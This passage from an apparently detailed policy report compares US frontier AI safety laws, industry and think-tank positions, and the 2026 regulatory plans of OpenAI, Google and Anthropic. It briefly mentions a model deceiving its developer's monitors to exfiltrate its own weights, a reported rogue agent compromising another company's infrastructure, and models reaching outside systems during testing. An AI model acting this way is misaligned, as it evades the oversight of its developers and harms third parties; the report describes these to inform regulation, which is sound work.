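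Under the federal text, the company must report to the Under Secretary by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, even if nobody has been hurt. If it reported ten days late, it could owe up to $10 million. State attorneys general who had opted in could see the report.

Under the state laws, the company owes no incident report on March 4, or on March 16, when California's 15 days would run out. If the thieves use the model in May to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the company has 72 hours to inform the New York office and both Illinois recipients once it learns enough to connect the death to the theft. It has 15 days from discovery to inform California. If more patients are in imminent danger, it must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. On a literal reading, though, the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply before the first injury, because until then the theft isn't a critical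 safety incident. The company may also have no way of seeing what the thieves do with the stolen weights.

The one exception is the states' deception clause, which could apply without any injury if the model itself had deceived the company's monitors to help copy its weights out and the episode showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

In California and New York, the company must already have published a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights. If investigators find that it skipped a protection described there, the state can fine it for breaking its own plan, even though it did not have to file a report. Illinois could not impose such fines until 2028.

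At $2 billion a year, this company would have $6 billion in revenue over three years, which passes the federal bill's revenue test for a very large developer. It would also need $10 billion in AI spending to be in that tier, or $1 billion to count as large. A profitable company that trained one big model as a sideline might spend less than $1 billion, and would then be a large developer under New York's law but not under the federal bill.

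A startup with $40 million in annual revenue has no duties under any of the four texts if it builds on other companies' models. If it trained the same 3 x 10^26 model and lost the weights, its federal report would be due at the same hour on Thursday as the larger company's, with the same daily fines for lateness. It would also have to file a model report on release. It would have the same state duties to report incidents as the larger company, but it would not face the main New York and Illinois fines or have to publish a framework there.

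The startup might still count as large under the federal bill. If its revenue had grown from $10 million to $20 million to $40 million, its three-year total would be $70 million, above the $50 million threshold. If it had also spent $1 billion on AI, it would need a framework and an annual auditor, and it would have to register.

### Following a plan and meeting a standard

Most of these duties require a developer to write a plan and follow it. An adequacy standard would require the plan to be good enough by a standard the developer didn't set. Suppose a plan promises a filter to stop a model from answering questions about growing dangerous viruses. An auditor in Illinois would check that the company built the filter and ran it as promised, but wouldn't have to judge whether it was adequate, such as whether a determined person could get around it.

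None of the three state laws sets a standard for how adequate a developer's safeguards must be. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for its disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The New York and Illinois laws do use the word "adequacy" in their lists of framework subjects, but it refers to the developer's own review of its safeguards before release.

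The FRONTIER Act comes closer, because its verification organizations apply an outside test to the safeguards themselves. The fines in that section are for failing to hire an organization, refusing it access, filing late or misleading reports, or failing to publish the redacted assessment. No clause fines a developer whose safeguards fall short. A developer must describe the corrections it has made or intends to make, and a prosecutor might argue that this implies a duty to make them. The licensing rules suggest otherwise, because when a developer leaves a correction undone, the consequence they set falls on the assessor's license.

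The Under Secretary's rulemaking power is less clear. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set "minimum requirements" for frameworks, and according to Trahan's summary, frameworks must conform to them. Those rules could in principle require strong safeguards. But the section requiring developers to write a framework lists its own requirements and doesn't mention the regulations, and the fines cover violations of that section. A developer could therefore argue that meeting the statutory list is enough.

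Only the emergency order lets the government directly stop a model because of the danger it poses, even if the developer has fully followed its plan. The order applies when a catastrophic risk is present or impending. If the risk falls short of that, a very large developer could receive an unfavorable assessment every six months, publish a redacted copy each time, and keep selling its model.

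## The case for relying on existing law

Technology companies, trade groups and the Trump administration think most of these duties are unnecessary, because existing laws and the agencies that enforce them can already deal with AI.

### Who holds the position

Much of the written case for relying on existing law dates from October 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) had asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and three large trade groups replied. They were TechNet, a network of technology executives; the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta; and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds.

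Their replies cover AI in general, with little about frontier models. Most of TechNet's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is about companies that want to use AI, such as hospitals, banks and trucking firms. It mentions frontier models in a passage on export controls and again near the end, where TechNet asks for a moratorium on state laws about developing them. CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) covers chips, copyright and state privacy rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers topics from Colorado's 2024 AI act to building permits for data centers.

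Investors and think tanks argue against model-based rules in particular. Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set out the firm's case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) that Congress should at least stop states from regulating frontier models.

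At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI developers train on, advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told ministers not to restrict open-weight models, which Meta releases and anyone can download and run, Rozen and Whittington reported for Reuters.

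Several proponents of this view call their approach "pro-innovation". TechNet wants a "pro-innovation regulatory ecosystem" and Thierer a "pro-innovation AI policy framework". The G20 ministers titled the first part of their statement "Pro-Innovation Policy Frameworks". CCIA speaks of a "light touch approach".

### Illegal harms, countless uses and expert agencies

Supporters of relying on existing law argue that most of the harms people fear from AI are already illegal. According to a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, civil rights law still applies to a company whose hiring tool discriminates. Thierer also points to product recalls and ordinary lawsuits as remedies. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research group, told the White House that technology-neutral statutes already address most AI-related harms. Perault compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes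 someone who hits another person with a hammer, but lawmakers have not created a separate regime for making hammers.

These writers want better enforcement instead. Perault suggests technical training for prosecutors, and a16z wants the Justice Department to survey how current laws work in AI cases and recommend fixes where they fall short.

Liability comes after the harm, however, and damages can do little about an incident that kills 50 people. Dean Ball, who drafted the model statute *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* and advised the Trump White House on AI that year, offers one answer. He writes that tort law, with its duty of reasonable care, suits a fast-changing technology better than static rules or licenses. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to take care before anything goes wrong.

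The case for relying on existing law depends on victims being able to sue the developer. But a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* warns against liability for people who are "not primarily responsible" for a harm, because founders who face crippling fines for what others do with their tools will build fewer of them. If the law focuses on the person who misuses a model, it may not deter someone who doesn't fear the law, such as a terrorist, and the developer would have less reason to make the model hard to misuse.

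The hammer comparison also supports a second argument, that rules should apply to uses because a model has countless uses. The same model can draft a lease, tutor a child and write malicious code, and a rule about how to build it adds costs to all three uses in order to prevent the last. Perault points out that Congress never regulated the protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who use them to break the law are still liable. In its recommendations for Trump's AI plan, a16z makes the same point about computers.

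Some dangers involve no outside user, though. A thief can copy a model's weights before anyone has used the model. Rozen and Whittington mention a hack in which a rogue OpenAI agent compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. A hammer can't do anything like that without someone using it. Governments also regulate how companies design some dangerous products. TechNet's own filing discusses federal safety standards for vehicles and the approval of medical devices.

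TechNet responds that such rules should set results and leave the methods to companies. A self-driving car, for example, would have to show a safety record at least as good as human drivers', whatever sensors it had. This is reasonable for cars because collisions are common enough to count. Regulators can't measure an AI model's record on catastrophes the same way, since they hope there will never be any to count. The closest equivalent would be an expert judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, which the FRONTIER Act's verification organizations would provide. Someone who consistently favors outcome standards might therefore prefer verification, the most demanding part of the federal bill, to the states' rules about publishing plans.

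The third argument is that existing agencies can judge AI in their own sectors better than a general AI regulator could, because they know those sectors. The Food and Drug Administration understands medical devices, for example, and bank regulators understand lending. David Sacks, who now advises Trump on AI from outside the government, told the G20 ministers that a "thicket of laws" already applies to AI and that he opposed a new regulatory body, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026).

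However, a general-purpose model belongs to no sector until someone builds it into a product, and many agencies lack the staff to assess one. TechNet concedes the staffing problem, saying that regulators who don't understand the technology tend to choose "prohibition or inaction", and proposes competitive pay, fellowships and staff exchanges with companies. For the dangers that no sector agency handles, a16z suggests that Congress direct a technical federal office to test models for national security risks, including the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and to evade human control. The description fits the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

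The trade groups want agencies to apply existing law, but they also want changes to it. The Chamber asks that discrimination claims about AI models require proof of intent, because statistical disparities can arise from what it calls "benign or system-level noise". Federal employment law lets workers challenge practices that have unjustified unequal effects, even if no one intended them. The Chamber's rule would therefore treat an algorithm more leniently than a human manager, which is hard to reconcile with technology-neutral law. The Chamber also wants a safe harbor for lenders whose AI models can't easily produce the specific reasons that the law requires them to give rejected applicants. In its reply to the same request, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) rejected the premise that existing laws hinder AI and described them as a necessary protection.

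### Outdated rules and small firms

CCIA argues that rules written early fit later technology badly. A regulation written for Deep Dream, an early image generator, might apply poorly to DALL-E, which came out only six years later and used a different technique. TechNet's example is stronger because it involves a real rule. When a commercial truck stops on a highway, federal rules require someone to place warning devices at three points along the road within 10 minutes, but a driverless truck has nobody to do it. In 2023 the companies Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. By late 2025 regulators had granted a temporary waiver but had not rewritten the rule.

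Unlike the truck rule, the state frontier laws mostly don't prescribe a method, because developers write and revise their own safety plans. But the laws' 10^26 threshold is fixed and could well go out of date.

Thierer proposes a "learning period", a time-limited moratorium on new state and federal AI mandates. Existing laws would stay in force while policymakers find out which problems need new rules. He cites as precedents the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from singling out online commerce for taxes, and a 2004 law that held back federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight. These precedents give little reason to expect a short pause, since Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016 and the spaceflight pause runs until 2028.

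CCIA also proposes a regular review of each regulation after it takes effect, modeled on factory quality standards. Congress could attach such a review to a frontier safety law as easily as to any other law. CCIA accepts that a minor burden on AI would not justify repealing a rule with large benefits.

Supporters of relying on existing law also argue that duplicate rules fall hardest on small firms. Perault says that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a startup can't, so regulating models gives big companies another advantage. TechNet complains that states define terms such as "high-risk AI" differently, so a company selling one national product needs several compliance programs. CCIA counted more than 1,100 state AI bills in the 2025 sessions, of which nearly 200 passed. The Chamber cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a research group,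 that Colorado's 2024 act could reduce employment by up to 40,000 jobs and output by nearly $7 billion.

These complaints are mostly about broad laws on the use of AI, such as the Colorado act, which the state has since replaced. The frontier laws do not cover startups that build on other companies' models. In October 2025, after Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 but before it took effect, CCIA itself told the White House that it had "not identified specific regulations that are already in effect" that harm AI development.

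CCIA was concerned about what might come next. It points to California's privacy agency, which once drafted a rule requiring risk assessments for all AI training. The agency then narrowed the rule to systems that make significant decisions about consumers. The episode supports CCIA's fear that regulators reach too far, but it also suggests that the ordinary public comment process can correct them.

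### The 1990s internet and competition with China

Thierer argues that light regulation has worked in the United States before. In the 1990s a Republican Congress and the Clinton administration declined to set up a "Federal Internet Bureau" or 50 state computer commissions, and American companies came to lead almost every part of the online market. According to federal figures Thierer cites, the digital economy accounted for $2.6 trillion in value added in 2022, about a tenth of the country's output, and 8.9 million jobs.

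The figures show how large the industry became, but not how much of its growth came from light regulation rather than from research funding, capital or a big home market. Congress also changed the law in the industry's favor instead of simply relying on existing law. It passed the tax ban and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The approach left problems that its present admirers want to fix. The White House now asks Congress to require AI services likely to attract minors to check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

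Andreessen Horowitz also supports new protections for children. It would ban children under 13 from AI services unless a parent consents, and require providers to write protocols for users who talk about suicide. R Street says that a learning period would leave existing remedies in place. Both thus respond to the internet's failures by proposing to correct specific harms as they appear. That works when early harms are small enough to learn from, as most online harms were, but supporters of frontier duties doubt that a first catastrophe would be that small.

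The last argument is about China. Thierer describes a "heated competition with China for global AI supremacy" and quotes Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who warns that if America regulates too much, the "industry moves somewhere else". The competition looks closer now than when Thierer wrote. Rozen and Whittington report that Chinese open-weight models are gaining ground with American companies.

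That competition depends on security as well as speed. A Chinese rival would gain more from stealing an American model's weights than from an American laboratory spending an extra week on paperwork, and rules on protecting weights address the risk of theft. TechNet would handle security through export controls. It calls the Commerce Department's control on exporting frontier models "an important national security safeguard", but wants the rule to depend less on a model's size and more on its capabilities and who will use it. This control is a model-based rule, so TechNet does not oppose all such rules.

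### The White House framework of March 2026

The administration adopted most of this case in the framework that Trump's December 2025 order had called for, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its main recommendations for developers are these:

- Congress should not create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. It should rely on existing agencies with expertise in their subjects and on standards led by industry.
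- States should not regulate AI development, because it is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security.
- States should not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.
- States should not unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it.

States would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and generally applicable laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and children.

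The clause on third parties is hard to reconcile with the promise to leave general laws alone. If a man used a chatbot to plan a stalking campaign and a state accused the developer of selling a defective product, the state would be enforcing a general law, as the framework allows, but it could also be penalizing the developer for the stalker's crime, which the framework forbids. The word "penalize" may cover only fines and not private lawsuits for damages, but the recommendation doesn't define it. The suits that eight attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October would probably survive either reading, because they concern the company's own marketing.

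The framework's only sentence on frontier risk recommends that Congress ensure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and make plans to deal with any concerns, in consultation with developers. It would not require developers to publish, test or report anything.

In other areas the White House asks Congress to fill gaps in existing law with new AI-specific law, including the protections for minors and a federal right against unauthorized AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. Its preference for existing agencies also seems less settled than the text suggests. In early September, according to Axios, officials were still debating a body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision. They had also finished, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release.

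### The Carolina Principles

In September the administration made its case to other governments. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told ministers from the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". According to his prepared remarks, which Rozen (2026) saw, countries signing the American proposal would agree to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations".

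In the document the G20 adopted, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), members aim to "focus any new regulation on novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address" and to fill gaps without duplicating existing protections. They also aim to apply sector-specific rules "where appropriate", prefer performance-based standards, and include the cost of delayed adoption when they assess a regulation. The text covers emerging technologies in general and doesn't name AI.

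Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that every G20 nation, including China and Russia, endorsed the principles on September 2. The principles are not binding, and G20 leaders were due to adopt them formally at their December summit in Florida. The Chamber of Commerce praised the ministers' consensus in *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity* (2026). The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, had taken a different view in July, saying that "innovation needs guardrails", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Trump Admin to Tell G20 Governments to Back Off From Regulating AI*.

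Such broad endorsement suggests that the principles constrain very little. France, Germany and Italy signed while subject to the European Union's AI Act, a far more detailed law than any American one. The adopted text does not call on countries to avoid new AI regulators, although The Star reported that it does and a White House official had said beforehand that the United States would press for this. The text even says governments should give regulators flexibility "where existing frameworks do not fit neatly". A country could sign it and still create an AI safety agency, arguing that frontier models were a novel consideration.

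### Whether frontier safety duties count as "novel"

Nearly every holder of this position would allow a new rule under some condition, but the conditions differ.

| Holder | Condition for a new rule | Would frontier safety duties meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| G20 | A novel consideration that existing law can't adequately address | Yes, where no existing law does the same job |
| TechNet | A demonstrable gap that guidance, enforcement or coordination can't close | Probably, if the rule is federal |
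| a16z | Evidence of marginal risk, the risk AI adds to what people could already do | For some risks, if tests show it |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | A gap in existing law, and a rule limited to "specific, tangible harms" | Doubtful before a serious incident |
| Thierer | The end of a learning period | Not during the period |
| Huang, in The Star | Actual harm | Not before harm occurs |

These conditions combine two tests: whether the law already deals with a risk, and whether the risk has caused harm yet. Frontier duties do better on the first test than on the second.

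A duty to report stolen weights is the easiest case. Prosecutors can pursue the thief under computer crime law, but a prosecution doesn't warn anyone that a dangerous model has been stolen. A negligence suit can't provide that warning either, because nobody has been hurt yet. Unless an existing rule already requires the warning, the duty fills a gap in the law, so it fits the wording of the Carolina Principles. Huang's test would exclude the duty until the thieves had done damage, when a report would be much less useful.

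Help with biological weapons is a harder case. Making such a weapon is already a crime, but an AI model might now give expert help to anyone who asks. a16z's idea of marginal risk is useful here because it focuses on how much a model adds to what a search engine or textbook already offers. Utah's failed bill had a similar exclusion, so a frontier law can include a test of marginal risk, and the idea need not be a reason to reject such a law. But someone has to run the test before release, which is itself a kind of safety duty.

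When these groups filed their comments in 2025, loss of control looked like the most hypothetical risk. The Hugging Face hack has made that risk harder to call "theoretical", even on Huang's terms. Supporters of relying on existing law could still say that computer crime and negligence law cover the damage, but whether those laws do depends on how courts treat a program that acts without its owner's instructions.

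Some supporters of this position already accept duties of this kind. TechNet would freeze state laws on frontier development only "until a federal regulatory framework and national standards are adopted", and it asks the administration to harmonize national standards for testing AI. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* says that the federal government should enact laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models. That is hard to reconcile with Perault's slogan, unless the firm's objection is really to states regulating development.

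In its more detailed roadmap, the firm suggests that Congress could require developers of all but the less powerful base models to disclose each model's developer, release date, intended uses, input and output types, languages, license terms and the period its training data covers. California, New York and Illinois require most of the same information from small frontier developers when they release a model. The roadmap leaves out the safety frameworks and risk summaries that those states require of large developers.

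Of those who put tort law first, Ball goes furthest toward new safety duties. His draft would apply to any developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months. These developers would have to publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, their planned response when a model crosses one, and their criteria for stopping training or release. The framework would also describe how the company secures unreleased weights and which outside authorities it will notify of incidents. Ball counts the theft of unreleased weights as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, which the three state laws do not.

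In return, for three years states could not impose new duties on how developers build and release models in four areas, including the disclosure of safety assessments. Ball would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce his draft under its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. The draft therefore needs no new regulator, and a president who held to the March framework could sign it.

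## The case for one narrow federal statute for the largest developers

Ball's draft is an early version of the middle position, whose supporters want Congress to put safety duties on the few companies that build the most capable models, leave other uses of AI mainly to existing law, and set a single national standard for frontier safety.

In June 2026 the three leading American laboratories each published a plan along these lines. OpenAI released *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2. Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework* about a week later, and Google followed with *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). The companies agree on much of what developers should publish. They differ most on what the government could do about a model that fails its tests.

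### Why the laboratories want a federal statute

For ordinary AI products, the laboratories accept much of the case for relying on existing law. Google writes that "if something is illegal to do without AI, it's illegal to do with AI". It still wants Congress to add some rules, such as requiring chatbots to remind young users that they aren't people and to show crisis resources to anyone who asks about suicide. OpenAI would leave protections for young people to the states.

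The companies say frontier models are different because their worst dangers are threats to national security. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, and OpenAI says only the federal government has all three. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that federal testing could prevent harm, whereas accountability comes after harm has occurred.

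Lehane also warns that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to enforce and would take developers' time away from safety, especially at small companies. This objection is weak against the current state frontier laws, which closely resemble one another and spare small companies their heavier duties, but it is better against what 50 legislatures might do next. The laboratories also want predictable treatment from the federal government. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives told Politico they wanted formal rules after the administration improvised restrictions on some releases in June.

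Arguing from the companies' side, Lehane concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". He wants public standards and independent verification instead, but only for a few well-funded laboratories, which would exempt startups and most researchers.

### What each company proposes

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
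|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of the most capable models; no figure | Developers of frontier models, at first those above 10^26 operations | Models above 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| Testing | Developer's tests, then a CAISI evaluation before release | Developer's tests, and a statement to the regulator before release | Developer's tests on four catastrophic risks |
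| Outside check | Annual compliance audit; periodic technical assessments | Annual audit of procedures, with a confidential report | Regular independent evaluation, with a public review |
| Incident reports | Yes; no deadline | Yes; no details | Within 15 days |
| Power to stop a release | None | None stated | Several options, including a ban on further releases |
| Liability | Continues for severe harms; no blanket safe harbor | No position | Compliance gives no protection from state liability law |
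| Preemption | State laws on the same frontier risks | No request | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's plan, and only for the functions it covers |

Google's plan depends on a new industry-funded body, the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which a federal agency would supervise and could overrule. It is modeled on FINRA, which polices stockbrokers in this way. Google argues that a private body could pay enough to hire AI experts and could rewrite its standards faster than a government department. FARO's board would mix independent directors with industry representatives. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, proposed a similar body on July 14. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

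FARO's auditors would first check whether a company had followed its own framework. They would judge the models themselves only after FARO had adopted technical standards. The company could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would then go only to FARO. Google wants to keep security weaknesses and trade secrets out of the wrong hands, but Illinois addresses the same problem by letting developers redact the public copy. It is also unclear how binding the audits would be. The paper cites regulators that enforce binding rules on their members, yet Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" in the post introducing the paper, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

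Under Anthropic's proposal, an independent evaluator would check compliance, read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine the model and publish a view on whether the developer had judged the remaining danger correctly. The technical assessments OpenAI proposes would also examine whether safeguards work, but the assessors would send their findings to CAISI, with no duty to publish them.

OpenAI's June text covers incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, that excludes a model that breaks into another company's computers while its developer is still testing it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached or tried to reach outside systems during testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. In September Lehane filled part of the gap by asking that developers be required to notify the affected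 organization promptly and in writing. Anthropic, like the FRONTIER Act, would make developers report stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, but it would allow them 15 days instead of the Act's 72 hours.

None of the three companies proposes a firm requirement that a developer's safety practices deal adequately with the risks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* mainly objects that no law or proposal includes such a requirement. OpenAI would require "appropriate safeguards" and an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't name anyone who could reject the explanation. Anthropic comes closest, because one of its enforcement options would let an agency act when an assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

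### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its route to a national standard "reverse federalism". States pass closely matching frontier laws that become a national standard in practice, and Congress then writes that standard into federal law and displaces the state versions. In July Lehane credited California, New York and Illinois with starting this process. He wants other states to keep to what he considers the essential elements: a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reports and audits.

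The approach gives Congress a text that legislatures have already debated, and it provides some rules while Congress has not acted. The laboratories already publish frameworks and model reports, so a federal disclosure rule could take effect quickly.

But states can converge on a law because it is good or because companies will accept it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. New York's act followed this pattern when it lost its ban on dangerous releases. If Congress codified only what the states agree on, it would leave out the stricter measures that were defeated. OpenAI responds that the federal law should build on the state laws, and it would add a formal role for CAISI.

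Once Congress acted, though, states could no longer experiment with frontier safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who generally liked the blueprint, accepts in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that federal law might displace state rules on some subjects, such as audits and transparency. He objects to displacing every state law on frontier risk, because Congress might never return to the subject. He also doubts that an administration would enforce the federal law evenly, or that million-dollar fines would matter to companies this large.

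Timing is another problem. OpenAI says that Congress should preempt state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". Preemption can take effect the day a president signs a bill, while CAISI would need years to develop its tests. During those years California's law would no longer apply and its replacement would not yet work. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) annotates OpenAI's blueprint and calls this the acute risk in the plan. Anthropic's condition, that Congress enact a strong law, doesn't fully solve the problem, because such a law could pass before anyone is ready to apply it. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving each state duty in force until the matching federal one is operating.

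### A mandatory evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. Its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", so the company would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. The requirement would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI doesn't say who would decide that.

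Khan concludes that this "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one. She likens it to a well-funded government red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, with a disclosure rule attached. The company would still have to explain itself in public before release and could face liability after a disaster. Khan thinks that is workable for most of what the blueprint covers, but she considers it the weakest point of the design for catastrophes, because disclosure doesn't prevent the release and a lawsuit can't undo the harm.

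Suppose the law gave CAISI 60 days to test a model, and on day 50 its testers found that the model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If the company believed its filter solved the problem, it could publish the findings with its reply, release the model on day 61, and comply fully with the evaluation rule. OpenAI's proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that lack a recognized safety evaluation, but agencies could still buy this model because it has had one.

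If CAISI was busy with two other models and hadn't finished by day 60, the company could release its model with no federal findings for the public to read. The purchasing rule would give it some reason to wait if it wanted federal customers. Otherwise, as Khan observes, the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. She estimates that the Great American AI Act implies funding of roughly $100 million a year. She thinks running the tests is comparatively cheap, and that the hard part would be paying experts whom the laboratories also want to hire and building classified computing facilities. If CAISI missed the deadline, she would give it a limited extension instead of giving the company automatic permission to release. That seems a clear improvement, because a company would lose a few weeks at most and would gain nothing from submitting a model when CAISI was short of staff.

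Khan worries more about what CAISI would measure. OpenAI gives priority to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and to loss of control, but neither has an accepted test. CAISI would develop the methods with the laboratories and rely partly on measurements they supply. Khan recommends published methods, independent validation and final authorship by CAISI. She also questions OpenAI's plan to have CAISI certify private assessors, because governments use private assessors when there are too many assessments to do themselves, and there are only about five frontier laboratories.

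Some commentators defend the absence of a veto. Ball called the blueprint reasonable because a civilian agency that tests mostly without classified procedures is less likely to become a licensing authority. He was comparing it with Trump's June order, which put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). If a single office can forbid a release, it can also delay one for political reasons. Mowshowitz argues that a formal veto may be unnecessary, since the government would step in if the results were alarming enough and the major laboratories would comply without a formal order.

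He is probably right about the most alarming results. But without a statute, any intervention would lack the notice, hearing and time limits that the FRONTIER Act attaches to its emergency order. An evaluation without a veto can work if someone else has the legal power to act on the findings, but OpenAI's blueprint gives no one that power. Congress could provide it by combining CAISI's evaluations with an emergency order like the FRONTIER Act's, which would keep the evaluator out of the decision to intervene.

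### How the companies' positions changed

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan. Google similarly asked, in its own comments, for AI applications to be regulated under existing rules and for federal preemption of "a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier development. By June 2026, both companies were proposing federal duties for themselves, and OpenAI was praising the laws of California, New York and Illinois as models.

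OpenAI's position shifted further over the next two months. On July 15 Lehane warned the states against "mission creep" and said that they shouldn't conduct highly technical safety reviews. On September 9 he called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation, urged Congress to act before it adjourned, and endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813, on designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. He still preferred that the federal government require such assessments, but said that California could "help establish the rules of the road" in the meantime. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills before, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has also pushed to toughen a California law that it originally opposed.

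A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded less eager. In an October interview with Politico he favored a "lighter touch regulatory stance", as the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* reports. He said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". The two positions are compatible if Altman meant everyday harms and Lehane meant catastrophic ones, a distinction the June blueprint also makes. But the quoted words don't make that distinction, and a member of Congress negotiating over a bill could fairly ask which statement represents the company.

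OpenAI's political connections add to the doubt. Its president, Greg Brockman, uses his own money to back Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigns against state AI rules. The Next Web points out that OpenAI also said nothing about a Florida proposal that would let the state suspend an AI company's operations, and suggests that the company's position on a state rule depends on whether it likes the rule.

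Anthropic has moved toward supporting stricter regulation. In 2025 it supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and asked for a federal transparency standard, and in 2026 it backed Illinois's SB 315. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were now clearly here and that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding regulation. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to block dangerous releases, with powers beyond those in current law or in the bills then before Congress.

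Anthropic goes further than the middle position in two ways. It wants a government agency that can stop a release or impose fines that grow with a company's worldwide revenue, and it would let states keep their full powers until Congress passes a strong law. That law would displace state rules only on specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's detailed plan is milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design, whereas Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of enforcement powers and says they could begin with "a lighter-touch model". It also lists safeguards against overreach. Under two of them, the agency could act only through a lawsuit and never on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to wait for a missing document, a flawed evaluation, or a finding of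 significant risk by the developer or its evaluator. If lawmakers adopted those safeguards, the power to stop a dangerous model would depend heavily on evaluators hired by the developers. Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases.

### The charge that companies support only rules they designed

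Critics suspect that these proposals serve the companies that wrote them. The Los Angeles Times columnist argues that the industry welcomes regulation as long as it designs the rules. He compares the choice of CAISI to the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried's 2022 campaign to have the underfunded Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulate his industry instead of the tougher Securities and Exchange Commission. CAISI is part of a federal standards institute, and he writes that virtually every AI company belongs to the institute's AI consortium.

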